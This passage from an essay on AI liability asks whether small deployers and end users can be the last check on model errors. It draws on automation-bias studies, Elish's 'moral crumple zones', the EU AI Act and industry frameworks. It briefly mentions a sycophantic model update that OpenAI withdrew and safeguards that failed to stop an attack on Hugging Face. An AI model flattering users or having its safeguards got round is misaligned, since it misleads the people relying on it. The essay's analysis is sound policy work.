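Reed and colleagues write that the firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, even though they adapt them in the settings where harm occurs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that few small firms have a written decision on whether their system is high-risk. It adds that teams asked who oversees the AI tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

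These are the impressions of people who work in the field, and we can't infer from them what share of small firms test their AI products. Staffing figures are a little more solid. Business surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, have found that roughly three-quarters of large companies employ IT specialists, compared with about one in seven companies with 10 to 49 employees. The surveys leave out most companies with fewer than ten employees, including our agency. An IT specialist may know nothing about testing AI, and a firm without one can hire a consultant, so these figures are only a rough guide to which firms can check a model.

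The effort needed to find a fault by testing depends mostly on how rare the fault is. If the chatbot gets one cancellation question in ten wrong, 30 test questions have a 96% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. An agency employee could ask them in an afternoon, so there is little excuse for skipping the test.

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations is harder to find. Running the 30,000 test conversations might cost only $300, but if an employee spends 30 seconds judging each answer, the job takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. All this would be for a chatbot that costs the agency $1,200 a year. The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, which it could do only if someone told it about the change. The software firm could spread the cost over 50 customers or have a second model judge the answers, though models from different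 companies tend to share some errors.

Small firms can therefore find common faults in their own products but usually not rare ones. This is narrower than the argument's claim, and I think it is easier to defend.

### How well people catch AI errors

A company that can't test everything can still have a person approve each answer or action. Reed and colleagues warn that these people may eventually approve whatever the AI suggests without using their own judgement. Experiments with professionals suggest this is a serious problem.

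In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew they should check it.

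Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

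*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar result from a study of 758 management consultants. On one business problem, chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but they make other mistakes, and a better model's mistakes may well be harder to spot.

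Errors were also more frequent in these experiments than they are in practice, which made the task easier. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. An employee who reads hundreds of good chatbot answers for every bad one has the same difficulty.

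Human checks can still be useful, but how useful depends heavily on what the person has to do. The doctors and radiologists had to judge a plausible suggestion against their own expertise, while a lawyer who wants to know whether a case exists can look it up. If the software firm displayed the relevant booking clause next to each answer, an agency employee would only have to compare two sentences. But the integrator decides whether to design the product that way, and the person doing the checking usually has no say in it.

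### The moral crumple zone

The person who fails to catch an error may take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

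One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little weight to the automation, which had taken over most of their work and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

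In a later case, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. According to investigators, the driver had been streaming a television show, so the driver was partly to blame. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine for hours and react within seconds when it failed, which people are known to be bad at.

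The idea fits an AI failure only if the person had little control and received a large share of the blame. A lawyer who files invented citations doesn't fit, because they could have looked up every case, so a fine seems fair. The agency fits better, because it had little control over the chatbot and bore most of the loss. An agency employee whose job was to skim the chat logs would fit even better if the owner blamed them for missing the answer.

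Elish's examples show that misplaced blame can happen, but not how often. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is some of the only direct evidence for generative AI, and it showed a modest effect.

Article 26 partly guards against this, at least on paper, by requiring overseers to have authority and support as well as training. An employee who is named as the overseer on an organisational chart but cannot switch the system off has no real control and would be easy to blame.

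### The case for keeping the last check downstream

The strongest reason to rely on deployers is that they know things nobody upstream can know. The agency knows its refund terms, its customers and how much a mistake would harm them. Teichmann argues that duties should fall on whoever has control, and points out that the creator of a foundation model cannot ensure that a human supervises it at a customer's office, which only the deployer can do.

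Deployers also decide how much damage a failure can do. They choose whether a chatbot may cancel a booking or only describe the terms, and which files an agent can access. They can also decide not to use the product. If deployers had no duty to check, some would put a chatbot in charge of refunds without testing it.

Hacker and Holweg see every output as the joint product of the provider that trained the model and the integrator that customised it. They therefore think the provider should test the original model with standard benchmarks, and the integrator should test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. If the original model behaved well under standard conditions, they think it would be reasonable to attribute a harmful output to the customisation.

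Dividing the testing this way is sensible, but that last inference fails for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 answers, a benchmark with 1,000 relevant questions would miss it about 90% of the time. The software firm could then get the blame for a flaw that was already in the model.

Many deployers, such as banks and hospitals, are large and well resourced. A customer that pays a provider millions of dollars a year can employ a testing team and speak directly to the provider's engineers. But large organizations can still fail to check a model's output properly, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government showed.

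Providers also act on safety problems after releasing a model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update for every user, which no deployer could have done. Sometimes the provider is itself the final safety layer. The safeguards that failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, for example, belonged to one of the world's most capable AI companies.

A weak last check can also be acceptable if the earlier ones are good. Suppose a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, the software firm's program catches 90% of the errors, and an agency employee catches half of the rest. Customers then receive one wrong answer in 20,000. The rate would be one in 10,000 without the employee and one in 2,000 without the program, so the program matters far more even though the employee checks last.

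This is a convincing case for giving deployers some responsibility. But the power to refuse a product is of little use to a company that can't find out how often the product fails. The earlier checks also help only if somebody builds them, and in the travel case nobody had a legal duty to do so.

### What small developers want

ACT (The App Association) is a trade group for small software companies. Its *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) proposes that responsibility for reducing a risk should go to those in the value chain with the knowledge and ability to do so. Companies that make foundation models would look for safety problems, document what they did about them, and explain the risks of foreseeable uses. Deployers would also have work to do, such as setting policies on how staff may use AI, but according to the framework, managing the risks will be harder for small and medium-sized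 organisations.

People without the same commercial interest also support the principle. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises an organisation to take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that standard, the model provider should measure how often its model invents terms, and the software firm should check the answers against the correct terms. The agency would be left with jobs it can do, such as supplying correct terms and reporting mistakes.

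The small developers' position is less convincing in asking that any requirements on small businesses be based on "demonstrated harms". A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations may go unnoticed at any one company for years, so a small firm could truthfully report no demonstrated harms while its customers occasionally lose $1,600. For this test to work, regulators would have to count harms across all the companies that use the same model.

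The framework also makes end users responsible for reviewing an AI's output before acting on it, if they know that AI is involved. Although it was written for small companies with the stated aim of matching duties to ability, it leaves the last check with the person who may know least. In September 2025, The App Association moderated a conference panel on liability, where one open question was who is responsible when users reasonably rely on faulty AI advice.

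### How each premise holds up

| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models still have faults at release | True. Testing before release cannot find every rare fault across thousands of uses. |
| The duty to catch them falls largely on deployers and users | Largely true of the providers' standard contracts. Under the AI Act, deployers' duties to oversee and monitor apply only to high-risk uses, and not before December 2027. |
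| Deployers and users often lack the means | True of small firms and rare faults, and of most users. Much less true of common faults, which a small firm can find with a few dozen questions, or of large deployers. |
| The last check is therefore the weakest | True when a user or a small deployer has to judge a plausible answer without a record to compare it with. False when the provider runs the system itself, or when the last check is a program that compares each answer with the correct terms. |
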